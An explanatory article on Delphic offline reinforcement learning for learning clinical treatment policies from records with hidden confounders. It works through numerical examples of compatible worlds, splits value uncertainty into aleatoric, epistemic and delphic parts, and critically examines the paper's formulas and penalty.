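# Alizée Pace's Delphic offline reinforcement learning under hidden confounding

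## Learning decisions from records that leave out a cause

Delphic offline reinforcement learning is a method for learning decisions, such as intensive-care treatments, from past records that leave out something the original decision-makers knew. It trains several models that all reproduce the records but represent the unrecorded factor differently, and it steers the learned decision rule away from actions whose estimated value varies a lot between the models. Alizée Pace, Hugo Yèche, Bernhard Schölkopf, Gunnar Rätsch and Guy Tennenholtz, of ETH Zurich, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and Google, posted the paper in June 2023. They presented it that summer at workshops, including SCIS (2023), a workshop on spurious correlations at the machine-learning conference ICML. The full version, *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2024),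 appeared at ICLR, another main machine-learning conference, and became chapter 6 of Pace's ETH Zurich doctoral thesis, *Predictions, Policies, Rewards* (2025).

### Learning from a clinician's records

Reinforcement learning treats decision-making as a loop. Each hour, for example, a patient in intensive care is in some state *s*, which includes blood pressure, heart rate and laboratory values. The clinician chooses an action *a*, such as starting a drug that raises blood pressure, and the patient moves to a new state. A reward *r* scores each step, say +1 for an hour of stable circulation and −1 for an hour of circulatory failure. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. A discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count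 for less.

The usual way to find a good policy is trial and error, which would be unacceptable with critically ill patients. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses records of past decisions and their outcomes. Researchers call the policy that produced those decisions the behaviour policy, written π_b. Here, it is how the clinicians made their decisions.

Most methods use the Q-value, the expected discounted total reward after taking a given action in a given state and then following a given policy. A learner with correct Q-values would only need to pick the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

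Q-values are hard to estimate correctly where there are few records. Suppose a hospital gave each of ten unusual treatments to only two patients, and each treatment works half the time. The chance that at least one of the ten worked for both patients is about 94%, and a learner that picks the highest estimate will then choose a treatment with a perfect record. If it could experiment, it would try the treatment, see it fail and correct the estimate, but it can't do this offline. The error also spreads, because the estimate for each state depends on the estimates for the states that come after. For actions missing from the data, Scott Fujimoto, David Meger and Doina Precup named the problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018). The usual remedy, called pessimism, is to lower the estimated value of actions whose value is uncertain.

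Pace and colleagues compare their method with three older ones. Behaviour cloning (BC) imitates the recorded decisions without using the rewards. Batch-Constrained Q-Learning (BCQ), introduced by Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, considers only actions that the behaviour policy was likely enough to take. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), from *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) by Aviral Kumar and colleagues, lowers the Q-values of actions the data do not support. The delphic method builds on CQL.

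CQL's penalty falls mostly on unsupported actions because, as the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, the rest of the training objective anchors the values of actions that occur in the data. This is a sensible way to protect against thin data, but it doesn't help when an action is common in the records and its recorded success rate is misleading.

### What the clinician sees and the learner does not

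A success rate can mislead when a hidden confounder, meaning an unrecorded factor, influenced both the action and the outcome. Pace and colleagues give the example of a physician who considers a patient's appearance or social circumstances, which are not recorded in the database. Similarly, human drivers adjust to road conditions that driving logs may omit, and those conditions also affect whether the drive goes well.

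The paper models such cases as a contextual Markov decision process, which is the loop described above plus a context *z* that stays fixed for the whole episode (here, one patient's stay). The context may affect the patient's first state, the rewards and how the state changes. The clinician sees *z* and acts on it, so the behaviour policy is π_b(*a*|*s*, *z*). The learner gets a file of states, actions and rewards with *z* left out, and must find a policy π(*a*|*s*) that does not depend on *z*. Although *z* is fixed for the episode, it can represent something that changes during the stay, because it can be a list with a separate entry for every hour.

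Write τ for a trajectory, the full sequence of states, actions and rewards in one stay. The probability that the clinicians' practice produces τ is then

$$P_{\pi_b}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\nu}\big[f_0\,f_1\cdots f_H\;\rho_0(s_0|z)\big]$$

The symbol 𝔼 with *z* ∼ ν under it is an average over the hidden factor *z*, whose distribution among patients is ν, for instance half mild cases and half severe. The term ρ₀(*s*₀|*z*) is the probability that a patient with this *z* arrives in state *s*₀. It is multiplied by one factor *f*ₜ for every time step *t*, from 0 to the last step *H*:

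$$f_t = T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t,z)\times P_r(r_t|s_t,a_t,z)\times \pi_b(a_t|s_t,z)$$

The three terms in *f*ₜ are the probabilities of the patient's next state (*T*), of the reward (*P*ᵣ), and of the clinician choosing action *a*ₜ given the state and *z* (π_b).

With enough records, the learner can estimate the left-hand side, the probability of each trajectory, to any desired accuracy. But every term on the right depends on *z*, which is not in the data, and many different sets of terms average to the same left-hand side. The terms are therefore nonidentifiable, meaning that no amount of recorded data can determine them.

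This matters when evaluating a new policy, which means replacing π_b(*a*|*s*, *z*) in the product with π(*a*|*s*). The resulting average over *z* depends on the remaining terms. The left-hand side alone is enough to measure how well the clinicians did.

### Two worlds with the same records

A case with one decision per patient makes this concrete. Pace and colleagues use a one-step example with several actions; two treatments, A and B, are enough to see the point. The trajectory shrinks to one action and one outcome, and the equation to

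$$P_{\pi_b}(a,r) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\nu}\left[\pi_b(a|z)\,P_r(r|a,z)\right]$$

In the records, clinicians gave A and B half the time each. A succeeded in 60% of cases and B in 50%.

World 1 has no hidden factor. Clinicians in effect tossed a coin, A works in 0.6 of patients, and B works in 0.5.

In World 2, half the patients are mild cases and half are severe, and the records omit which is which. Clinicians gave A to 80% of the mild patients and 20% of the severe ones, and B to the rest. A succeeds in 0.7 of mild cases and 0.2 of severe ones. B succeeds in 0.5 of both. For every 1,000 patients, the two worlds produce these expected counts:

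| Record | World 1 | World 2, mild | World 2, severe | World 2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, success | 300 | 280 | 20 | 300 |
| A, failure | 200 | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| B, success | 250 | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| B, failure | 250 | 50 | 200 | 250 |

The World 1 column and the last column are identical. A's success rate of 0.6 in World 2 comes from 500 patients, 400 of whom were mild cases: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6.

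If everyone gets A, it succeeds in 0.6 of cases in World 1, as before. In World 2, the patients on A are no longer mostly mild, so its success rate drops to 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. B still succeeds in 0.5 of cases in either world. Giving everyone A is therefore better in World 1, and giving everyone B is better in World 2. Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) pointed out the same reversal in the paper's example, in the version for a workshop at KDD, a data-mining conference.

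| Policy | Success rate in World 1 | Success rate in World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| B for everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A or B by coin toss | 0.55 | 0.475 |
| The clinicians' own | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Only giving B to everyone and following the clinicians' own policy score the same in both worlds. The older methods do badly in World 2. The records omit severity and are split evenly between A and B, so behaviour cloning learns to choose between them at random. It scores 0.475, compared with the clinicians' 0.55. A method that maximises the recorded rewards chooses A and scores even lower. BCQ and CQL are pessimistic about rare actions, but that would not prevent this choice, because half the patients received A.

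To express how strongly the hidden factor swayed the clinicians, the paper borrows a ratio from the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, the confounding strength Γ:

$$\Gamma = \max_{z,z',s,a}\frac{\pi_b(a|s,z)}{\pi_b(a|s,z')}$$

Γ is the largest ratio between the probabilities of one action in one state under two values of the hidden factor *z*. In World 2, a mild patient receives A with probability 0.8 and a severe one with probability 0.2, so the ratio is 4. The probabilities are reversed for B, which gives the same ratio, so Γ = 4. In World 1, Γ = 1, which means there is no confounding. The records alone cannot determine Γ, because the same records are consistent with both values. Γ also describes only the clinicians' choices. If A had worked equally well in mild and severe patients, Γ would still be 4, but the recorded success rate would be correct. Pace and colleagues therefore also require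 *z* to affect the rewards or the course of the illness.

The bias can also make a treatment look worse than it is. Suppose clinicians had given A to 20% of mild patients and 80% of severe ones, with success rates of 0.8 and 0.55. A's recorded success rate would again be 0.6 (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.55), but giving A to everyone would now succeed in 0.675 of cases. With no limit on the hidden factor's influence, A's success rate for everyone could lie anywhere from 0.30 to 0.80, because half the patients received A and 0.6 of them did well, but the records contain nothing about how the other half would have fared on A.

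### Why more records do not help, and what would

Worlds 1 and 2 give each of the four kinds of record the same probability, so any file is equally likely in both, whether it covers a thousand patients or ten million. Someone who starts out thinking World 2 is twice as likely as World 1 should still think so after reading every record. A larger database would give more precise estimates of the rates 0.6 and 0.5, but it would not help anyone choose between A and B.

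The most direct way to tell the two worlds apart is to randomise treatment. If a coin decides who receives A, the group on A contains mild and severe patients in equal parts, and its success rate will be near 0.6 in World 1 and near 0.45 in World 2. With 200 patients on A, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a gap of 15 points would be hard to miss. Recording severity, *z*, also works and requires no new trial. An analyst can then calculate A's success rate separately for mild and severe patients and weight the two rates by each group's share of all patients, which gives 0.45 in World 2.

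When *z* was not recorded, a suitable proxy variable can sometimes be used to remove the bias. If clinicians judged severity purely from a triage score, and the score is in the file, then comparing patients with equal scores removes the bias. In causal inference, such a score is called a back-door variable. A front-door variable is a measured step between treatment and outcome that carries the treatment's whole effect and that severity does not influence. Using either kind requires an assumption about how the hospital works, which may not be possible to confirm from the records alone.

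Sensitivity analysis requires only that the analyst assume an upper limit on Γ and calculate the range of values it allows. A limit of 2, for example, would exclude World 2 but not milder versions of it. Someone who knows the field has to supply the limit, and Pace and colleagues object that the resulting ranges are often too wide to guide a long sequence of decisions with many variables. Their method is for cases where *z* is unrecorded, experiments can't be run and no good proxy exists. It keeps a collection of compatible worlds and measures how much the estimated value of an action varies between them. Each world is a full account of the hidden factor, the clinicians' policy and the outcomes that reproduces the records.

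### Confounding and missing information

Information missing from the records causes confounding only if the behaviour policy used it. If World 2 had the same patients and treatment responses, but its clinicians, like the learner, could not see severity and chose treatments by coin toss, severity would still strongly affect the outcome and still be missing from the records. But the group given A would be half mild and half severe, so A's recorded success rate would be 0.45, which is the correct rate for giving A to everyone. Γ would be 1, and the learner would correctly prefer B.

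A policy that could use severity would give A to the mild patients and B to the severe ones, and would succeed in 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6 of cases, compared with 0.5 if every patient gets B. No method limited to the recorded state can close that gap. Confounding adds a separate error by producing wrong estimates about the policies the learner could actually carry out.

Researchers often deal with missing information by giving the learner a memory, so that it can infer the hidden factor from how the patient has responded so far. Pace and colleagues argue that memory does not remove confounding, because the recorded histories reflect the choices of clinicians who knew *z*, and the histories change once the learned policy makes the choices instead.

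## What delphic uncertainty is and how it differs from noise and lack of data

### Compatible worlds

Worlds 1 and 2 are both compatible worlds for the records of A and B. In their Definition 4.1, Pace and colleagues describe a world *w* as a list of six items. The first item, 𝒵_w, is the set of values the hidden factor *z* can take. The other five are the world's versions of the terms in the trajectory equation: how common each value of *z* is, what state patients arrive in, how rewards follow from actions, how states follow from actions, and how the clinicians choose. The world is compatible if the trajectory equation, with these terms, gives every trajectory τ the probability it has in the records.

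The match must be exact. If A succeeded in 0.4 of severe cases instead of 0.2, with the rest of World 2 unchanged, A's recorded success rate would be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64, and enough records would rule that world out.

Delphic uncertainty is the variance of an estimated value across compatible worlds. It is called delphic because the word describes things that are ambiguous and opaque.

### Splitting the variance

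Two other sources of uncertainty were already familiar in machine learning. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in outcomes, so patients in the same state who get the same treatment can fare differently. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data, and more data of the same kind reduces it. Theorem 4.2 of the paper splits the variance of a value estimate into aleatoric, epistemic and delphic parts.

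In the theorem, the value *Q* of an action is the result of three random draws. The first draw picks a world *w* from *P*(*w*), a distribution over compatible worlds. The second picks θ, the parameters of the value model in that world, from those that are plausible given the data. The third picks *Q*, for example from a normal distribution whose mean and spread are set by θ. This last draw adds the randomness of outcomes, which an expected value would average out.

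The proof uses the law of total variance, which holds for any two random quantities *X* and *Y*:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(X|Y)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[X|Y])$$

If *Y* sorts the cases into groups, the variance of *X* is the average variance within the groups plus the variance of the group averages. The first term equals 𝔼[*X*²] − 𝔼[𝔼[*X*|*Y*]²] and the second equals 𝔼[𝔼[*X*|*Y*]²] − 𝔼[*X*]². When they are added, 𝔼[𝔼[*X*|*Y*]²] cancels, leaving 𝔼[*X*²] − 𝔼[*X*]², the variance of *X*.

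Taking worlds as the groups gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(Q) = \mathbb{E}_w[\mathrm{Var}(Q|w)] + \mathrm{Var}_w(\mathbb{E}[Q|w])$$

Within one world, the law applies again with θ as the grouping:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Q|w) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}[\mathrm{Var}(Q|\theta,w)\,|\,w] + \mathrm{Var}_{\theta}(\mathbb{E}[Q|\theta,w]\,|\,w)$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives the theorem:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Q) = \mathbb{E}_w\Big[\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}[\mathrm{Var}(Q|\theta,w)|w]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\theta}(\mathbb{E}[Q|\theta,w]|w)}_{\text{epistemic}}\Big] + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta}[\mathbb{E}[Q|\theta,w]|w]\big)}_{\text{delphic}}$$

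Pace and colleagues illustrate it with three extreme cases, each of which leaves a single term:

- With unlimited data and one compatible world, both *w* and θ are known, and only the randomness of outcomes remains.
- With one compatible world, no randomness in outcomes and few records, only the uncertainty about θ remains.
- With unlimited data and no randomness, but several compatible worlds, only the delphic term remains.

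The paper describes the first case as one with no confounding, but that is not quite enough to make the delphic term disappear. World 1 has no confounding, and its records are still compatible with World 2. The term disappears only if one world alone is compatible with the records, a condition Pace mentions in the thesis as an alternative. So a delphic term calculated over all compatible worlds measures how much confounding could have mattered. It can't show how much confounding there was, because the same weights give the same term whether World 1 or World 2 is real.

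### Treatments A and B with unlimited data

Suppose the hospital has unlimited records of A and B, so the epistemic term is 0, and each world has a weight of one half. An outcome that is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise has variance *p*(1 − *p*). For A, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in World 1 and 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475 in World 2. Their average, 0.24375, is the aleatoric term.

A's success rates of 0.6 and 0.45 each lie 0.075 from their mean, 0.525, so the delphic term is 0.075² = 0.005625. The two terms add up to 0.249375, which is the variance of an outcome with a success probability of 0.525. B succeeds in half of patients in both worlds, so its delphic term is 0.

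| Treatment and weights on Worlds 1 and 2 | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Delphic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, equal weights | 0.24375 | 0 | 0.005625 | 0.249375 |
| A, 3 to 1 | 0.241875 | 0 | 0.004219 | 0.246094 |
| B, any weights | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

For A, the aleatoric term is about 43 times as large as the delphic one, but it matters less to the choice of treatment. Good and bad luck even out over thousands of patients, but the difference between a 60% and a 45% success rate remains.

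The middle row of the table shows the effect of *P*(*w*). If World 1 is three times as likely as World 2, A's delphic term falls from 0.005625 to about 0.0042 (0.75 × 0.25 × 0.15²), and if World 1 gets all the weight, the term falls to 0. The theorem holds for any weights. The paper requires only "some distribution" over the compatible worlds, and the records can't be used to choose that distribution.

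### What two worlds leave out

Worlds 1 and 2 are two of infinitely many worlds compatible with the records. If we assume only that outcomes lie between 0 and 1, A's success rate could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.80, as stated earlier, and by the same reasoning B's could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a lower limit of this kind for whole sequences of decisions. With a single decision it reduces to

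$$\underline{Q}(a) = P(a)\,\mathbb{E}[r|a] + (1-P(a))\,r_{\min}$$

Here *P*(*a*) is the share of patients who received the action, 𝔼[*r*|*a*] is their average reward, and *r*_min is the lowest possible reward. For A, this gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.30. When more decisions follow, the formula also assumes that patients who did not receive the action would have moved to the worst possible next state.

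Worlds 1 and 2 cover less than a third of A's range and a single point of B's, so B's delphic term of 0 depends on which worlds were included in the calculation. Suppose a World 3 is the same as World 2, except that B's success rate is 0.6 in severe cases and 0.1 in mild ones. The clinicians gave B to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones, so B's recorded success rate is still 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5, and World 3 is compatible with the data. The success rate would now be only 0.35 if everyone received B, compared with 0.45 if everyone received A. With a weight of one third on each world, the delphic term is 0.005 for both A and B and no longer gives a reason to prefer B.

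Putting half the weight at each end of A's range would raise its term to 0.0625, about eleven times the two-world figure. The variance also doesn't show direction, because it rises whether the added world is one in which A works much better than recorded or much worse.

### Whether it is a third kind of uncertainty

The main argument for treating delphic uncertainty as a separate category is that more data of the same kind does not reduce it. Standard measures of epistemic uncertainty also miss it. One method is to train many models on resampled versions of the data and measure how much they disagree. With unlimited records from World 2, every model would estimate A's success rate at 0.6, so the measured epistemic uncertainty would be 0 even though every estimate would be wrong by 0.15.

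*Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) had already split ignorance about a treatment's effect into three sources. A patient may be unlike anyone in the data, similar patients may all have received the same treatment, or the records may omit a confounder. Measures of epistemic uncertainty detect the first two but not the third. When a confounder was missing, the paper's models gave similar estimates near the training data, but all of them were wrong. Pace and colleagues credit this work with separating confounding from aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Their 2024 paper adds a measure based on variance across worlds and uses it to learn a policy for a sequence of decisions.

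The argument against a third kind is that delphic uncertainty is epistemic uncertainty that needs a different sort of data. A's success rate is a fixed but unknown number, and either a randomised trial or records that included severity would reveal it. The possible responses that Jesson and colleagues list include both recording more confounders and collecting more data on similar patients.

The theorem's three-way split depends on treating *w* separately from θ. If *w* is instead treated as one more unknown parameter, the epistemic and delphic terms merge into the variance of 𝔼[*Q*|θ, *w*] over both, and the formula has only two terms. What counts as aleatoric uncertainty also depends on what the records contain. In World 2, the difference between mild and severe patients accounts for 0.0625 of A's outcome variance of 0.2475. The learner has to count that part as chance, but a clinician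 who can see severity would not.

"Third kind" is therefore best read as a practical label. It is useful because a hospital can learn from it that collecting another million records of the same sort would be a waste of effort.

Statisticians have studied the same situation under the name of partial identification, in which the data narrow a quantity down to a range and no further. Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, describes what happens to a Bayesian analysis, which starts from prior beliefs and updates them on data. As the sample grows, the updated beliefs settle on the range of values compatible with the data, but they stay spread out across it. Jiang (2016), in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*, traces this result back to work by Dale Poirier in 1998 and summarises it in one equation:

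$$p(\lambda,\theta|D) = p(\lambda|D)\,p(\theta|\lambda)$$

In this equation, λ is what the data *D* can determine, and θ (a different θ from the one in Theorem 4.2) is the quantity of interest. The first factor becomes more concentrated as data accumulate, but the second is the prior and never changes. In the hospital example, λ corresponds to the distribution of the records and θ to the choice of world, so *P*(*w*) acts as a prior that data from more patients cannot correct.

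Such weights can still be useful. Gustafson simulated a drug trial in which some patients ignore their assigned treatment, so the data give only a range for the drug's effect. Using the location of that range to update the prior typically put about 15% more probability density on the true effect than simply cutting the prior off at the ends of the range. But the simulation drew the true effects from the same prior, so the gain depends on the prior being about right.

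*Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) recommends reporting the range and the prior alongside the Bayesian result. For treatment A, that would mean giving the range of 0.30 to 0.80 and the weights on the worlds along with the delphic term. *Bayesian inference in a class of partially identified models* (Kline and Tamer, 2016) goes further and draws conclusions about the range itself, with no prior on where the true value lies within it.

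### Asking an expert for a limit

Sensitivity analysis also avoids weighting the worlds, because it reports the whole range of values that an expert's limit on confounding allows. The limit can apply to Rosenbaum's ratio Γ. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, use a related limit, as do Jesson and colleagues. They assume that the odds of treatment for patients with a particular value of the hidden variable differ from the odds for all patients in the same state by at most a given factor. They also call this factor Γ, but *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses Λ, which avoids confusion with Rosenbaum's ratio.

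Half of all patients received A, so the overall odds are even. A limit of Λ = 2 then means that the probability of receiving A was between one third and two thirds for every type of patient. For the records of A and B, the possible success rates are:

| Limit Λ | Probability of receiving A, by type of patient | Success rate of A | Success rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1.25 | 44% to 56% | 0.55 to 0.64 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
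| 2 | 33% to 67% | 0.45 to 0.70 | 0.38 to 0.63 |
| 4 | 20% to 80% | 0.38 to 0.75 | 0.31 to 0.69 |
| None | 0% to 100% | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

The two ranges first touch at Λ = 1.25. A hidden factor that changed the probability of receiving A from 50% to 44% for some patients and to 56% for others could erase A's lead. An experienced clinician can judge whether such a factor is plausible, and in intensive care it surely is.

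A wrong limit can cause large errors, especially if it is too low. In simulations by Jesson and colleagues with a true limit of about 4.5, assuming 1.6 gave a policy error of 3.99, compared with 0.13 for the correct limit. Assuming 4.5 when the true limit was 1.6 raised the error only from 0.07 to 0.38. With sensible limits, the approach can work on real data. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, learned treatment policies from an observational study by the Women's Health Initiative and checked them against its clinical trial. In settings with realistic confounding, their policies could improve on the baseline, while policies that ignored confounding did harm.

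Pace and colleagues say their method needs "arguably less domain expertise" because nobody has to supply Γ. Instead, an analyst chooses the number of worlds and the strength of the penalty, using quantitative checks. But the analyst must also choose a prior over *z*, which is harder to check. In the experiments, *z* has 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, chosen at random for each world, and its prior is a normal distribution with a variance of 1, 0.1 or 0.01 in each dimension. These settings help to determine which worlds the method finds, so they act as an implicit *P*(*w*). An analyst can use predictive accuracy to identify a world that fits the records badly, but not to decide between two that fit equally well. Pace and colleagues add worlds until the delphic uncertainty levels off, which shows that the estimate is stable for those priors but not whether other priors would give a different one.

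The method requires less input from experts, but it replaces an assumption that a clinician could dispute with one that is hard to interpret. A doctor could say whether colleagues would double the odds of giving a treatment because of something they saw at the bedside, but few doctors would know whether an unnamed variable should have a prior variance of 0.1 or 0.01.

In a simulation where the true confounding strength, Γ, was 46, Pace and coauthors discarded every trained world that did not satisfy that limit. Only two of the ten were left, so an expert who knew the true Γ would have rejected most of the worlds that the priors and training had produced. The resulting policy did worse, which they attribute to a poorer estimate of delphic uncertainty. They also acknowledge that expert input may be useful for judging how much confounding to expect and how heavily to penalise it.

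## How the method estimates the uncertainty and penalises actions

Delphic ORL, the paper's algorithm, first trains a set of neural networks called world models, each representing one compatible world. It then runs CQL with a penalty based on how much the value estimates vary across the world models.

### Training one world model

Each world model has three parts. An encoder maps a patient's trajectory τ to a probability distribution over the hidden factor *z*, written ν_w(*z*|τ). In World 2, 280 of the 300 patients who did well on A were mild cases, so a well-trained encoder would give such a patient a 93% chance of being mild. A second network, π_b,w(*a*|*s*, *z*), gives the probability of each action under the clinicians' policy. The third part estimates a Q-value, the total reward if action *a* is taken first and the clinicians make every later decision. The factor *z* is a list of numbers,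 and training does not determine what they mean.

Pace and colleagues train the three parts together by maximising this objective over the records:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\in\tau,\ z\sim\nu_w(z|\tau)}\left[\log\pi_{b,w}(a|s,z)+\alpha\log Q_w^{\pi_b}(s,a,z)\right]-\beta\,D_{KL}\left(\nu_w(z|\tau)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

To estimate the expectation, training takes a recorded state and action from a stay and draws a *z* from the encoder's distribution for that stay. The first term increases with the probability that the policy network gives to the action the clinician took.

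The second term does the same for rewards, with weight α. Because the Q network is a classifier over 200 quantiles, the term makes sense as the log-probability of the total reward. Taken literally, the formula is the logarithm of a value, which would be undefined for a negative value. For sepsis, the total reward is taken directly from the record, while for intensive care it is the next reward plus an estimate of later rewards.

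The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for one patient differs from the prior *p*(*z*), the same for all patients. This term, weighted by β, penalises the encoder for all the information it puts into *z*. In the June 2023 version, Pace and colleagues put α on the policy term instead, which is the same objective with α and β rescaled.

If α and β are both 1 and the first two terms are summed over a stay, the objective cannot exceed the log-probability that the model gives to the recorded actions and rewards, so it is called the evidence lower bound. Raising the bound tends to improve the model's fit to the records.

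The choice of β affects how much hidden confounding the learned worlds contain. Suppose the encoder stores in *z* which treatment each patient received, so that one value of *z* always means A and the other always means B. The first term then improves from log 0.5 to log 1, a gain of 0.69, and the divergence term subtracts 0.69β. With β = 1 the two cancel, so this world and World 1 score equally. A β below 1 favours the world in which the hidden factor dictates the treatment, and a β above 1 favours the world with no hidden factor. All of these worlds fit the records of A and B equally well. β therefore has a role similar to that of the confounding strength Γ, although nobody has to supply Γ. Pace and colleagues tune α and β on how well the model predicts held-out records, which can't settle the choice of β. A low β is one possible reason why eight of their ten sepsis worlds exceeded the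 true limit on Γ.

### Whether the trained worlds are compatible

Definition 4.1 requires a compatible world to reproduce the probability of every trajectory, including the states, so the algorithm's listing specifies all six items of a world. But the trained model has networks only for *z*, the clinicians' choices and the Q-value, and none for the patient's first state or for how one state leads to the next.

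With one decision per patient and no recorded state, as with A and B, the actions and rewards are the whole record, so a model that fits them fits all the data. In longer stays, a model could fit the actions and total rewards of diabetic and non-diabetic patients even if no transition probabilities, combined with its *z*, would reproduce the recorded glucose levels. That world would be incompatible with the records, but the training doesn't check for this. Some of the measured delphic uncertainty may therefore be ordinary modelling error. Pace and colleagues acknowledge that how best to approximate the set of compatible worlds is an open question, and that a better approximation would probably improve the calibration of their estimates.

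### From one world to an ensemble

The worlds differ because each has random settings for *z*, with 1 to 16 dimensions and a prior variance between 0.01 and 1. The number of dimensions limits what *z* can express. Changing the prior variance doesn't change that limit, because a network can make up for a hundredfold smaller variance by multiplying *z* by ten in its first layer. The variance can only affect which of the possible worlds training reaches.

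Pace and colleagues tested 5 to 20 worlds and chose 10 for sepsis and 15 for intensive care, the numbers at which the delphic uncertainty levelled off. They trained each world on five bootstraps, or resampled versions of the data, so sepsis needed 50 trained models and intensive care needed 75.

The bootstraps separate the epistemic and delphic terms in Theorem 4.2. The variance between the five models of one world, averaged over worlds, estimates epistemic uncertainty, and the variance between the worlds' averages estimates delphic uncertainty. The separation is imperfect because an average of only five models is still noisy. If each world has its own bootstraps, about a fifth of the epistemic variance ends up in the delphic estimate. More records would reduce this amount.

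### The formula for the value of an action

Each world model has learned values under the clinicians' policy, but the algorithm needs values under a new policy π. Pace and colleagues estimate them with importance sampling, which reweights recorded decisions by how much more or less often the new policy would make them:

$$Q_w^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\nu_w}\left[\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{b,w}(a|s,z)}\,Q_w^{\pi_b}(s,a,z)\right]$$

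The delphic uncertainty *u*(*s*, *a*) is the variance of this quantity across worlds. The ratio corrects for only one step, and inside the brackets the clinicians still make all the later decisions. The formula therefore measures the uncertainty of a single departure from their practice, not of a whole course of treatment under π.

That single step also wrongly applies the importance sampling ratio to one fixed action. Importance sampling gives the value of a policy when it averages over the actions the clinicians took. The value of giving A to everyone is A's success rate averaged over mild and severe patients, without the ratio.

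The detailed version of the algorithm makes this worse because its policy is greedy, so π(*a*|*s*) is 1 for the action with the highest Q-value and 0 for the rest. The formula then gives every other action a value of 0 in every world, and therefore a variance of 0. Only the preferred action would receive a penalty, which would tend to be larger where the clinicians seldom chose that action, because the formula divides by their probability of choosing it.

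| Treatment | World 1 | World 2 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, printed formula, when preferred | 1.20 | 0.94 | 0.017 |
| B, printed formula, when preferred | 1.00 | 1.56 | 0.079 |
| A, without the ratio | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.0056 |
| B, without the ratio | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The printed formula gives success rates above 1, and it assigns the larger variance to B, even though B works equally well in both worlds. A strong penalty would also not make the policy settle on B. While the policy prefers A, the penalty lowers A's value until B's is higher. At the next policy update, the penalty applies to B instead, and the policy returns to A.

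This reading follows the formula as printed, but one of the paper's own tests suggests that the software may compute something else. Pace and colleagues generated 5,000 records from their one-step, three-action example and reported delphic uncertainties of 0.29, 0.02 and 0.28. A greedy policy with the printed ratio would have made two of them zero. If the larger experiments used the printed ratio, the penalty would have discouraged departures from common practice, whether or not confounding was the reason to avoid them. Pace and colleagues conjecture that their penalty may partly pull the learned policy towards the observed one.

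An appendix describes a variant that avoids the difficulty by dropping the ratio, drawing *z* from the prior and averaging the world model's learned Q-values. This average does not depend on π, and for A and B it gives the last two rows of the table if the prior matches the mix of patients. Pace and colleagues call the variant's results promising, but it still assumes that the clinicians make all later decisions.

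### The penalty

Q-learning repeatedly moves each Q-value towards a target, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Delphic ORL lowers that target:

$$Q'_{\text{target}}=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here λ is the strength of the penalty. Each update reduces the squared difference between *Q*(*s*, *a*) and the target, together with the CQL term. That term pushes down the Q-values of all actions and pushes the recorded action's Q-value back up.

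On the records of A and B, CQL alone, with the weight of 1 used in the sepsis experiments, would move A's value from 0.60 to about 0.58 and B's from 0.50 to about 0.52, so A would still rank higher. Adding the delphic penalty, with equal weights on Worlds 1 and 2 and no ratio, changes A's target to 0.6 − 0.005625λ and leaves B's at 0.5. B therefore ranks higher once λ exceeds about 17.8. CQL's term doesn't change this threshold, because A and B are equally common.

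The method subtracts the penalty from A's recorded success rate of 0.6. If it had started from the average over the two worlds, 0.525, a λ of 4.4 would have been enough. But the average can rank the actions wrongly. In the test with three actions, the true success rates were 0.41, 0.50 and 0.41, and the world models' averages were 0.46, 0.53 and 0.59. A learner that maximised the average would have chosen the third action, one of the two worst, whereas Delphic ORL, with the penalty, chose the second, which is the best.

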